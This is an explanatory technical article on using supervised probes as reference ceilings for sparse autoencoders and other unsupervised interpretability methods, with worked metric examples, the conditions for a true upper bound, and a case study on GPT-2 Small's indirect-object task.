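# Supervised concept extractors as a ceiling for unsupervised interpretability methods

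## What is being compared, and why use a supervised reference?

A neural network converts each input into long lists of numbers before it produces an output, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. In supervised methods, a researcher supplies labeled examples, such as sentences marked as French or not French, and the method finds patterns in the numbers that track the label. Unsupervised methods, such as the popular sparse autoencoder (SAE), use no labels. They find regularities in the numbers alone, which researchers hope are the concepts the network uses.

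An unsupervised method might find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but its results are hard to check because there are no labels for those concepts. One remedy is to pick some concepts that do have labels, train a supervised method on the same model activations, and treat its score as the most that the unsupervised method could have reached. Researchers call this reference score a ceiling, an upper bound or a skyline. Suppose an SAE scores 0.60 at detecting French text and the supervised method scores 0.95. The argument is that the activations contained the information and the SAE missed a good part of it. If the supervised method also scores only 0.60, the SAE is probably not the problem.

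### Activations, directions and labels

An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one place (a layer, an attention head, a token position) for one input. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google used in many SAE experiments, the main activation vector has 2,304 entries.

Most work on SAEs assumes that concepts are directions in this space. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the usual form of this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, in which each concept has its own direction and the directions are nearly at right angles to one another. Because the directions can overlap a little, a network can hold many more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. SAEs rest on a stronger version of this hypothesis, in which every activation is approximately a sum of a few such directions, each with a non-negative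 weight.

A *concept label* is an annotation, by a person or a machine, of whether a concept is present in an input. A *supervised extractor* is any method that uses concept labels to find a concept in activations. The most common is the *linear probe*, a classifier that computes a score $w \cdot a + b$ from the activation $a$. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that the score is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. A simpler method, *difference of means*, uses $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ as the concept's direction, where $\mu_1$ is the average activation with the concept and $\mu_0$ is the average without it.

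Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use a close relative, the average with the concept minus the overall average $\mu$. If a fraction $p$ of inputs contains the concept, then

$$\mu_1 - \mu = (1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

so the two recipes give the same direction and differ only in length. Repeating the calculation for every value of every labelled variable yields a *supervised feature dictionary*. *SAGE* (2024) builds such dictionaries by least squares instead, fitting all the vectors together so that their sums come as close as possible to the activations.

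### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximate activation $\hat{a}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction, and that direction together with its coefficient on each input makes up one *latent*. There are usually far more latents than dimensions: an SAE for Gemma-2-2B may have 73,728. Training minimises

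$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the coefficients times a constant $\lambda$. Some newer variants drop the penalty and simply keep the $K$ largest coefficients.

A small example shows how this objective can trade accuracy for sparsity. Let activations have two entries and let the dictionary hold three directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The network produces the activation $(3.2, 3.9)$. A simple encoder measures how far the activation extends along each direction, giving 3.2, 3.9 and 5.04, and keeps only the largest value. The decoder then returns $5.04 \times d_3$, or about $(3.02, 4.03)$. The squared error is 0.05, which is 0.2% of the activation's squared length. The coefficients $(3.2, 3.9, 0)$ would have rebuilt the activation exactly, but with two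 active latents. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.55 with one latent and 0.71 with two, so training favours the single latent.

Now suppose the network had combined two concepts, French at strength 3.2 along $d_1$ and legal language at strength 3.9 along $d_2$. The active latent represents "French legal text". The reconstruction is excellent, but the separate latents for French and for legal language are inactive, even though the text is French and legal. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list this merging of concepts, which they call feature composition, among the known failures of SAEs. They also list feature splitting, where one concept is split across several latents, and feature absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers.

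An SAE's loss does not refer to concepts, so the directions in its dictionary are only candidates. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes them that way, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, says an SAE should not be taken to reveal "the" unique set of features.

### The gap the older measures left

For some years researchers nonetheless judged SAEs mainly by the quantities in the loss. In *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the lack of ground-truth labels for what goes on inside language models. Karvonen and colleagues admitted when they announced the suite that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is".

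Reconstruction is the weakest of the old measures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic activations built from known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. In real activations from some models, a single direction carries up to 99.9% of the variance, so an SAE can score well by reconstructing that direction and little else. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports a dictionary that explained 99.96% of the total variance but only two thirds of the variance outside the dominant direction.

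Good reconstruction and sparsity together are not enough to show that an SAE is informative. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide SAE could give every activation its own latent and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, but we would learn nothing from it. Optimizing for sparsity can also do harm. Every pig is a mammal, so latents for "pig" and "mammal" should both fire on a text about pigs. But the sparsity penalty is lower if the latents are instead "pig" and "mammal except pig", because they convey the same information with one fewer active latent.

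Automatic explanation tests whether a latent's firing is predictable. One language model reads texts on which the latent fires and writes a description, and a second model uses the description to predict where else the latent will fire. Korznikov and colleagues tried this on SAEs whose directions they had held close to random starting values throughout training. These scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The constraint was fairly mild, since it required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which left up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to change. But the result fits what the test measures, because a predictable latent need not match any unit that the network itself uses.

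From 2024, researchers used supervised references to supply the missing standard. Makelov and colleagues computed one for a sentence-completion task whose variables earlier work had identified. They called it an "ideal" reference in their 2024 preprint and a "canonical skyline" in the published version. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used models of chess and Othello, where the board position supplies the labels. *SAGE* aimed to automate the search for places in a model where a supervised dictionary can be built.

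### Scoring a detector on labelled examples

To compare an SAE with a probe, one treats both as detectors of the same concept and scores them on the same labelled inputs. Usually a *label-selected latent* represents the SAE: the researcher searches the whole dictionary for the latent that best predicts the labels, although the SAE itself was trained without them. Take ten sentences, four of them French, with these invented outputs:

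| Sentence | French? | Latent's activation | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 5.0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | yes | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | yes | 0 | 0.60 |
| 5 | no | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| 6 | no | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 7 | no | 0 | 0.20 |
| 8 | no | 0 | 0.10 |
| 9 | no | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | no | 0 | 0.05 |

Count the latent as firing whenever its activation is above zero. It fires on five sentences, and three of those are French. *Precision* is the share of firings that are correct, here 3/5 = 0.60. *Recall* is the share of French sentences that the latent catches, 3/4 = 0.75. *F1* combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

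$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} = 0.67.$$

The probe, with its threshold at 0.5, also fires on five sentences. Four are all the French sentences and one is not French, so its precision is 0.80, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.89.

All of these figures depend on the threshold. If the latent had to exceed 0.75 to count as firing, it would no longer fire on sentence 6, and its F1 would rise to 0.75. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn French sentence gets a higher score than a randomly drawn non-French one, with ties counting half. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The latent ranks 17 of them correctly and ties on four, so its AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. The probe misorders only one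 pair (sentences 4 and 5), so its AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96.

### Ceiling, floor and recovery score

The probe's score in this example is the *supervised ceiling*. By itself it invites a flattering calculation: 0.67 is 75% of 0.89, so the latent seems to have found three quarters of what there was to find. But a detector that fires on every sentence would have a precision of 0.40, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57 without having learned anything. A score of this kind is the *floor*, and the *recovery score* measures how far the unsupervised method has climbed from the floor to the ceiling:

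$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{unsupervised score} - \text{floor}}{\text{supervised ceiling} - \text{floor}} = \frac{0.67 - 0.57}{0.89 - 0.57} = 0.30.$$

The figure has dropped from three quarters to less than a third. With AUROC, where guessing always gives a floor of 0.5, the same two detectors give a recovery of 0.64. So a recovery score means little without its metric and floor. The score can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes erratic when the floor and ceiling are close, because dividing by the small gap between them magnifies small errors in either.

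Karvonen and colleagues use a fraction of the same form in one of their tests. They train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it picks up gender along with profession. Then they delete the SAE latents most associated with gender and test the classifier on balanced data. The SAE's score is the gain in accuracy divided by the gain that a probe trained directly on profession would give.

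The floor is harder to choose than the ceiling. Chance is often too low a floor, because a search through thousands of latents will find some that match a label by luck. Klotz and colleagues therefore run the same search on an SAE with random weights and subtract its score. Another option is to randomise the network instead of the SAE. When Karvonen and colleagues probed Pythia-1B, an open language model, they got 94% accuracy from the trained network and 84% from a copy with random weights, presumably because even untrained layers preserve a good deal of information about which words a text contains. The most demanding comparison is with the nearly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues. On a test that selects the single best latent for each concept, ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 and the nearly random ones 0.69, where guessing gives 0.50. The ordinary SAEs were therefore 0.22 above chance but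 only 0.03 above the nearly random ones. However, the nearly random SAEs had learned something, since their encoders trained freely, so 0.69 is too high to be a strict floor.

### Three uses of the reference

Researchers put the same supervised score to three different uses, and the same result can mean different things in each.

The most modest reason to use a supervised reference is as a partial check that expected concepts are present. If a model plainly represents the language of a text, a good SAE should have a latent for it. Even when a probe isn't treated as a ceiling, it can show on which inputs a latent fails. In their test for absorption, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for each initial letter and look for words that the probe classifies correctly but the SAE's main latents for that letter do not fully account for. They leave out words that the probe gets wrong, since it would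 be unfair to expect the latents to do better. The check is partial because labels are few. The probing tests in *SAEBench* cover 35 yes-or-no tasks, while the larger SAEs in the suite have about 65,000 latents. Concepts without labels go unexamined, as they do in concept bottleneck models, which are networks built to reason through a fixed list of named concepts. More labels help. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that a version of the probing tests with 113 datasets was the most reliable of the tests he audited, though it still struggled to separate variants of the same SAE design.

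A probe can also be an alternative to an SAE. Someone who wants to detect a particular concept and has the labels can train a probe directly, so an SAE has to add something to be worth using. SAEs have often done badly in this comparison. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence that SAEs underperform logistic-regression probes, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks. They keep those tasks partly because some are meant to diagnose SAEs rather than solve a practical problem. Comparing probes and SAEs as tools doesn't require a theory of the best possible score, only a test of which does better on new data with an acceptable amount of resources.

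The third use treats the supervised score as an upper bound, which is a stronger claim. A supervised score well above the unsupervised one is supposed to show that the concept was in the activations and that the unsupervised method failed to extract it. The argument applies to other unsupervised methods as well as to SAEs. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) reports that on one dataset, DBpedia, every unsupervised method stayed near chance while logistic regression with labels solved the task. The paper suggests that the information, though linearly represented, may not have been prominent enough for a method without labels to pick up. Klotz and colleagues reason in the same way about images of birds. All their SAEs scored well below a linear probe on the same activations, and they conclude that individual latents recover only part of the attribute information present.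 This use requires the probe's score to be a real maximum, so an SAE that beat the probe would show that the supposed ceiling was too low.

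## When does a supervised extractor set a true upper bound?

The claim that an unsupervised method cannot beat a supervised one rests on a simple fact about maxima. Call any rule that turns an activation $a$ into a score or a yes-or-no decision a *readout*, and write $S(f)$ for the result of readout $f$ on some test, such as its accuracy. A supervised method uses labels to search a class $F$ of readouts. For a linear probe, $F$ contains every rule of the form "fire when $w \cdot a + b > 0$". The ceiling is the best score in the class:

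$$S^*_F = \sup_{f \in F} S(f).$$

If an unsupervised readout $g$ belongs to $F$, then $S(g) \le S^*_F$, because $S^*_F$ is the best score in $F$. This holds regardless of how $g$ was found, so the same bound applies to an SAE latent and a random direction if both belong to $F$.

The argument that a supervised extractor sets an upper bound needs five conditions. Both methods must read the same activations and be scored with the same metric on the same test distribution. The unsupervised readout must belong to the class that the supervised method searches, and the supervised score must be the highest that any member of that class can achieve.

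### Same activations, same metric, same data

A probe from one layer gives no limit for an SAE trained at another, because a concept's direction can change between layers. This mismatch is easy to miss. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed difference-of-means directions for 17 concepts through the layers of 29 language models. He divided each model into stretches of layers, each around a point where the concept's examples are furthest apart. The average cosine similarity between the directions at the start and end of a stretch was 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have left it at about 0.970.

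The same problem arises when the probe and the SAE latent use different token positions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) probe only the last token of each text and note that earlier work pooled SAE latents over many tokens. A last-token probe cannot set an upper bound for a pooled latent, because pooling uses activations that the probe doesn't receive.

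A ceiling on one metric is also not necessarily a ceiling on another. For example, if ten of 1,000 inputs contain a concept that the activations encode only faintly, the most accurate linear rule may be never to fire. That rule has an accuracy of 99.0% and an F1 of 0. A latent that fires on eight of the ten and on twelve other inputs has a lower accuracy, 98.6%, but an F1 of 0.53. If the latent is itself a linear rule, the best F1 for a linear rule is at least 0.53, but a probe trained for accuracy won't reach it.

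A probe that is optimal on its training data is not necessarily the best member of $F$ on a different test distribution. In the *SAEBench* biographies, for example, a readout of gender is as accurate as a readout of profession until the researchers balance the data. An unsupervised latent for profession would then easily beat the gender readout.

### Which SAE readouts does a linear probe cover?

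Whether the unsupervised readout belongs to $F$ depends on the SAE's design. A ReLU latent is active when $w \cdot a + b > 0$, where $w$ is its encoder row and $b$ collects the offsets. The activations that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU, in which a latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold, moves the boundary but keeps it flat. So does any further cut-off $t > 0$ applied to the latent. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these regions for several SAE designs.

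A linear classifier can use any half-space, including the one picked out by a thresholded ReLU or JumpReLU latent. The best linear classifier is therefore at least as accurate as any single latent of this kind, no matter how many one searches. The same holds for F1 and any other metric that depends only on the yes-or-no decisions.

The best linear score isn't quite an upper bound on the AUROC of a ReLU latent. Suppose the activations vary along one line and three inputs have the positions 5, −1 and −10, with the concept present at 5 and −10. Using position as the score ranks one of the two positive-negative pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.5. Reversing the sign also gives 0.5, and there are no other linear rankings on a line. A ReLU latent changes the scores to 5, 0 and 0, which keeps the correctly ranked pair and turns the misranked pair into a tie, so the AUROC rises to 0.75.

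TopK SAEs, which keep only the $K$ largest coefficients, break containment altogether, because whether a latent is active depends on its competitors. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give a one-dimensional example with three latents, of which the SAE keeps two. For an activation $x$ the latents score

$$z_1 = 1, \qquad z_2 = x + 2, \qquad z_3 = -x + 2.$$

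At $x = 0$ the scores are 1, 2 and 2, so latent 1 has the lowest score and stays off. At $x = 2$ they are 1, 4 and 0, and at $x = -2$ they are 1, 0 and 4, so latent 1 is on in both cases. It is active when $x$ is below −1 or above 1, and no single threshold on $x$ can reproduce this. If a concept is present at −2 and 2 and absent at 0, latent 1 detects it perfectly, while the best linear classifier gets two of the three inputs right.

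*SplInterp* (2025) proves that the activations that switch on a particular set of TopK latents form a convex region with flat sides. But a latent can belong to many such sets, so the full region where it is active is a union of these convex regions and need not be convex itself. In experiments on ten image classes and five review ratings, Zhang and colleagues found that a single TopK latent gave the best F1 for 12 of the 15 concepts, ahead of every combination of ReLU latents they tried. They think the competing latents may supply extra boundaries. The results suggest that this flexibility is useful, but the experiments only compared SAEs with one another, so they don't show that TopK latents beat linear probes in practice.

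Classifiers that combine several latents can also pick out some concepts that a linear probe can't, even when each latent is an ordinary ReLU. On the same line as before, the latents $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ add up to $|x|$, so firing when the sum exceeds 1 again picks out both ends. Zhang and colleagues show the effect in two dimensions with a synthetic concept surrounded on all sides by other concepts. One ReLU latent reached an F1 of 0.405, and requiring seven latents to fire together raised it to 0.887.

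Many comparisons use more than one latent. Kantamneni and colleagues pick the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activations differ most between inputs with and without the concept, and train a logistic regression on them. A logistic regression on $k$ ReLU latents has the form of a neural network with one hidden layer of $k$ units, so bounding its performance would require searching over all such networks rather than over linear probes.

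### Linear storage without linear access

One might hope that nonlinear readouts have little to gain, since the linear representation hypothesis already makes each concept a direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show why that does not follow. They separate *linear representation*, in which the activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, from *linear accessibility*, in which a linear probe can recover each weight. If the network stores concepts with strengths $z_j$ along directions $v_j$, then a probe with weights $b_i$ for concept $i$ measures

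$$b_i \cdot a = z_i\,(b_i \cdot v_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference from other concepts. In superposition the overlaps cannot all be zero. If each is 0.05, twenty other active concepts of strength 1 can add up to a false signal as large as the real one. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out that scaling up the activation does not help, because the signal and the interference grow by the same factor.

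A nonlinear decoder can do better by looking for the small set of concepts that jointly explains the activation. Suppose there are $m$ possible concepts and at most $k$ are active at once. Classical results in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, say that on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. Garg and colleagues prove that linear recovery needs at least on the order of

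$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

dimensions, and that a similar limit applies when the task is only to classify each concept as present or absent. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put in a million concepts with 100 active at a time, and get about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear. These figures set the unknown constants in both formulas to 1, so they are rough, but the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B would fall between them.

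The theorem concerns recovering every concept from every sparse input. A linear probe can fail this strict standard and still be right about a particular concept nearly all the time. The figure for nonlinear recovery also assumes that the decoder knows the concept directions, which an unsupervised method must first learn.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether an unsupervised method could outperform a linear probe, which they call a "supervised skyline". They mixed synthetic concepts into a smaller number of dimensions and learned a dictionary without labels. They used an iterative procedure to compute the sparse coefficients separately for each activation, instead of an SAE's one-pass encoder. They then trained the same kind of classifier on these coefficients and on the raw activations to predict whether a given concept's value exceeded 0.5.

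The test inputs contained combinations of concepts that were missing from training. For instance, concept 1 might appear only with concept 2 during training and only with concept 3 at test time. With up to 500 concepts, the classifier on the unsupervised coefficients reached 0.92 accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. With more concepts, the learned dictionary got worse and the probe overtook the classifier. When the researchers supplied the true dictionary, the classifier's accuracy stayed near 0.97 for every number of concepts tested.

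The result violates two conditions of the ceiling argument. The coefficients are not a linear function of the activation, and the probe was optimal for data that differed from the test data. The lead of 0.09 cannot be attributed to either cause alone. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, without a deliberate shift in the data, the same method led the probe by only 0.17 percentage points.

### The ideal ceiling and the fitted one

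Even when the unsupervised readout does belong to $F$, nobody observes $S^*_F$. What a researcher reports is the score of one fitted probe $\hat{f}$, trained on a limited number of labels. Call $S^*_F$ the *ideal ceiling* and $S(\hat{f})$ the *fitted ceiling*. The fitted probe is itself a member of $F$, so

$$S(\hat{f}) \le S^*_F \qquad \text{and} \qquad S(g) \le S^*_F.$$

These two inequalities don't determine whether $S(\hat{f})$ or $S(g)$ is larger. The fitted ceiling estimates the ideal one from below, so an unsupervised readout can score between the two.

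If the probe beats a latent by 0.20, the latent is at least 0.20 below the ideal ceiling, because a better probe would only widen the gap. But if the probe and the latent tie, they may both be excellent or both be poor. A ceiling that is too low also inflates the recovery score of any method that scores above the floor.

Test sets also add some noise. With 1,000 independent test inputs, an accuracy of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.01, so a latent could by chance appear to beat the ideal ceiling by a percentage point. Choosing the best of many latents on those same inputs makes this more likely.

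### How far a fitted probe can fall short

A simple statistical model shows how much the two ceilings can differ. In it, half of the inputs contain a concept. Activations with the concept are $\mu + \varepsilon$ and those without it are $-\mu + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is a vector of length 1.5 and the noise $\varepsilon$ has $d = 2{,}304$ independent standard normal coordinates.

Take any direction $u$ and fire when $u \cdot a > 0$. For an input with the concept, $u \cdot a$ is normal with mean $u \cdot \mu$ and standard deviation $|u|$. The readout is correct with probability $\Phi(u \cdot \mu / |u|)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $x$. By symmetry, inputs without the concept give the same figure. If $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $\mu$, then

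$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(|\mu| \cos\theta).$$

The best direction is $\mu$ itself, with $\cos\theta = 1$, so the ideal ceiling is $\Phi(1.5) = 0.93$. A nonlinear readout could not improve on it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two class densities is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}|a - \mu|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}|a + \mu|^2 = 2\,\mu \cdot a,$$

which is linear in $a$, so the best possible decision rule is a linear one.

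Now fit a difference of means to $n$ labelled activations, half from each class. Each class average uses $n/2$ activations, so its noise has variance $2/n$ in every coordinate. The difference of the two averages has noise variance $4/n$. Halving the difference leaves its direction unchanged and gives

$$m = \mu + \xi,$$

where $\xi$ has variance $1/n$ in every coordinate. The error in any one coordinate is small, but there are 2,304 of them, and together they give $|\xi|^2 \approx d/n$. A random error in so many dimensions is also nearly at right angles to $\mu$. It follows that $m \cdot \mu \approx |\mu|^2$ and $|m|^2 \approx |\mu|^2 + d/n$. Putting $u = m$ into the accuracy formula gives

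$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\mu|^2}{\sqrt{|\mu|^2 + d/n}}\right).$$

With $n = 144$ labels, the squared length of the error is $d/n = 16$, about seven times the signal's squared length of 2.25. The accuracy is $\Phi(2.25/\sqrt{18.25}) = \Phi(0.53) = 0.70$.

Suppose an unsupervised method has found a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to $\mu$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(1.5 \times 0.8) = \Phi(1.2) = 0.88$, so it beats the supervised probe by 18 points although its direction is visibly imperfect. The probe draws level when its own cosine, $|\mu|/\sqrt{|\mu|^2 + d/n}$, reaches 0.8. Squaring and solving for $n$ gives

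$$n = \frac{d}{|\mu|^2}\cdot\frac{0.8^2}{1 - 0.8^2} = \frac{2304}{2.25}\times\frac{0.64}{0.36} \approx 1{,}820.$$

The following table shows how the fitted ceiling rises with the number of labels. It also shows the recovery score the same unsupervised direction would get at each label count, with chance as the floor.

| Labels | Cosine of the probe to $\mu$ | Fitted ceiling | Recovery score of the unsupervised direction |
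|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.92 |
| 576 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.08 |
| 1,820 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 9,216 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The unsupervised direction never changes, but its recovery score falls from 1.92 to 0.89. Training accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because each training activation contributes its own noise to $m$, which pushes that activation's score towards the correct side by about $d/n$. With 144 labels, the probe would classify nearly all of its training examples correctly but get 30% of new ones wrong. A better check is to plot the test score against the number of labels and see whether the score has levelled off.

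A method without labels could find a better direction than a method with them, because unlabelled activations also carry information about $\mu$. Their variance is $1 + 1.5^2 = 3.25$ along $\mu$ and 1 in every direction perpendicular to it, so with enough data the direction of greatest variance points along $\mu$. A few labels are then enough to identify which end means "present". SAEs train on far more activations than anyone is likely to label, and choosing among directions that an SAE has already learned can take fewer labels than fitting 2,304 weights from scratch.

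Learning a good probe is harder in this model than in many real cases. The model's noise is equally strong in all directions, whereas the variation in real activations is often concentrated in a few, which a well-regularised probe can exploit. Stronger concepts also need fewer labels: doubling the length of $\mu$ cuts the number needed from 1,820 to 455. But labelled datasets of this size are common. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, train their probes on at most 1,024 examples, and whether that is enough depends on the concept.

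### Probing as a measurement of information

Researchers in computational linguistics met the same problem before SAEs became popular. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed to treat probing as the estimation of *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(y; a) = H(y) - H(y \mid a).$$

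Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, measured in bits, and $H(y \mid a)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation and draws the best possible conclusions from it. Nobody can compute the second term directly. A probe, however, assigns a probability $q(y \mid a)$ to each label, and its average value of $-\log_2 q(y \mid a)$ on new data, called the cross-entropy, estimates

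$$H_q(y \mid a) = H(y \mid a) + \text{the average divergence of } q \text{ from the true probabilities}.$$

The divergence is never negative. A probe therefore overstates the remaining uncertainty, and

$$I(y; a) \ge H(y) - H_q(y \mid a).$$

Pimentel and colleagues estimate that the uncertainty about an English word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. A probe on the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, reduced this to 0.23 bits. The activations therefore contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech, and a better probe might reveal more.

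In this account, a probe gives a *lower* bound on what the activations contain. It becomes a ceiling for other readouts only if its probabilities match the true ones. Pimentel and colleagues conclude, contrary to the common advice to keep probes simple, that one should use the best-performing probe available, however complex. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) adopts the same criterion, though it concedes that a high estimate does not show how the information is arranged among the neurons. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends comparing against randomised controls in addition to measuring cross-entropy.

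The theory does contain a real upper bound. By the *data-processing inequality*, no function of the activation can carry more information about the label than the activation does:

$$I(y; g(a)) \le I(y; a).$$

This bound applies to TopK latents, combinations of latents and iterative sparse coding, since all of them are functions of the activation. The containment argument still holds, with $F$ enlarged to include every possible readout. But the bound is the true mutual information, which is known to be hard to estimate from high-dimensional vectors, as *Bird's Eye* (2021) notes.

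Pimentel and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of its context. In principle, one can identify a word from its BERT activation and then look up its fastText vector, so BERT must carry at least as much information. Yet for Turkish parts of speech, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the probe on fastText only 0.23. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages, even though the researchers trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data. They attribute this to limited training data. As in the Gaussian model, the fitted ceiling fell below a score that the ideal ceiling must equal or exceed.

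Enlarging the class of readouts creates another problem. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about a label as the sentence does, because the sentence could be recovered from them. Pimentel and colleagues infer that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the network. A powerful enough probe on the first layer of a language model might determine whether an argument is valid, but an SAE at that layer should hardly be penalized for having no latent for validity.

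A linear class avoids much of this problem because a linear probe can't do much computation, but it leaves out TopK latents and most combinations of latents. A larger class includes those, but more of the score then comes from the probe's own computation. Pimentel and colleagues suggest measuring how easily a probe can extract information instead of how much information there is, but they do not define ease. Until there is a definition, a supervised ceiling is only meaningful relative to a stated class of readouts, such as "the best linear classifier on these activations".

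## How close do sparse autoencoders come when a task's variables are known?

A supervised reference is easiest to build for a task that researchers already understand, because they know which variables to label and where in the network to look for them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda used such a task in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. The May 2024 preprint found that SAEs gave less control over the model than supervised features did, but the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 found that some SAEs were competitive.

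### The task and its three variables

The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the *indirect object* (IO). John, whose name occurs twice, is the *subject* (S). A third variable, Pos, records which name comes first. The dataset has 216 names, so the three variables have 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 possible combinations.

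The model is GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model that completes about 91% of the test sentences correctly. To detect effects too small to change the answer, the researchers measure the *logit difference*, the log-probability of the indirect object minus that of the subject. It averages about 3.3. At that value, the right name is about 27 times as likely as the wrong one.

The three attributes come from earlier work by Kevin Wang and colleagues, who traced the task to 26 of the model's attention heads, components that move information between token positions. Some heads detect the repeated name. Others pass on its identity and position, which "name mover" heads use to copy the other name to the output. When Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by its first, second and third names instead of by these attributes, the resulting dictionary approximated the model's behaviour poorly.

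### A dictionary made of averages

For each head, the researchers build a supervised feature dictionary with one vector per attribute value. With $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, the vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is

$$u_{\mathrm{IO=Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \mathrm{IO = Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

Sentences with Mary as the indirect object have many different subjects and both name orders, so the effects of those attributes average out and mostly Mary's own contribution remains. The researchers used 20,000 sentences for these averages. Adding three features to the overall average then rebuilds the activation for a sentence $p$:

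$$\hat{a}(p) = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\mathrm{IO}(p)} + u_{\mathrm{S}(p)} + u_{\mathrm{Pos}(p)}.$$

Here is an invented example with activations of two numbers and an overall average of $(1, 1)$:

| Attribute value | Feature |
|---|---|
| Indirect object is Mary | (2, 0) |
| Indirect object is Anna | (−2, 0) |
| Subject is John | (0, 1) |
| Subject is Paul | (0, −1) |
| Indirect object comes first | (0.5, 0.5) |
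| Indirect object comes second | (−0.5, −0.5) |

For a sentence that names Mary and John and puts the indirect object first, the reconstruction is $(1,1) + (2,0) + (0,1) + (0.5,0.5) = (3.5, 2.5)$. Subtracting Mary's feature and adding Anna's gives $(-0.5, 2.5)$, which is the reconstruction for the same sentence with Anna in place of Mary.

The method is fairly safe against irrelevant labels. If a head has no linear information about an attribute, the average activation is the same for every value of that attribute, and the attribute's features shrink to zero as the data grows. But if two attributes describe the same fact, each contributes the full vector, so the reconstruction counts it twice. The researchers recommend least squares instead for overlapping attributes.

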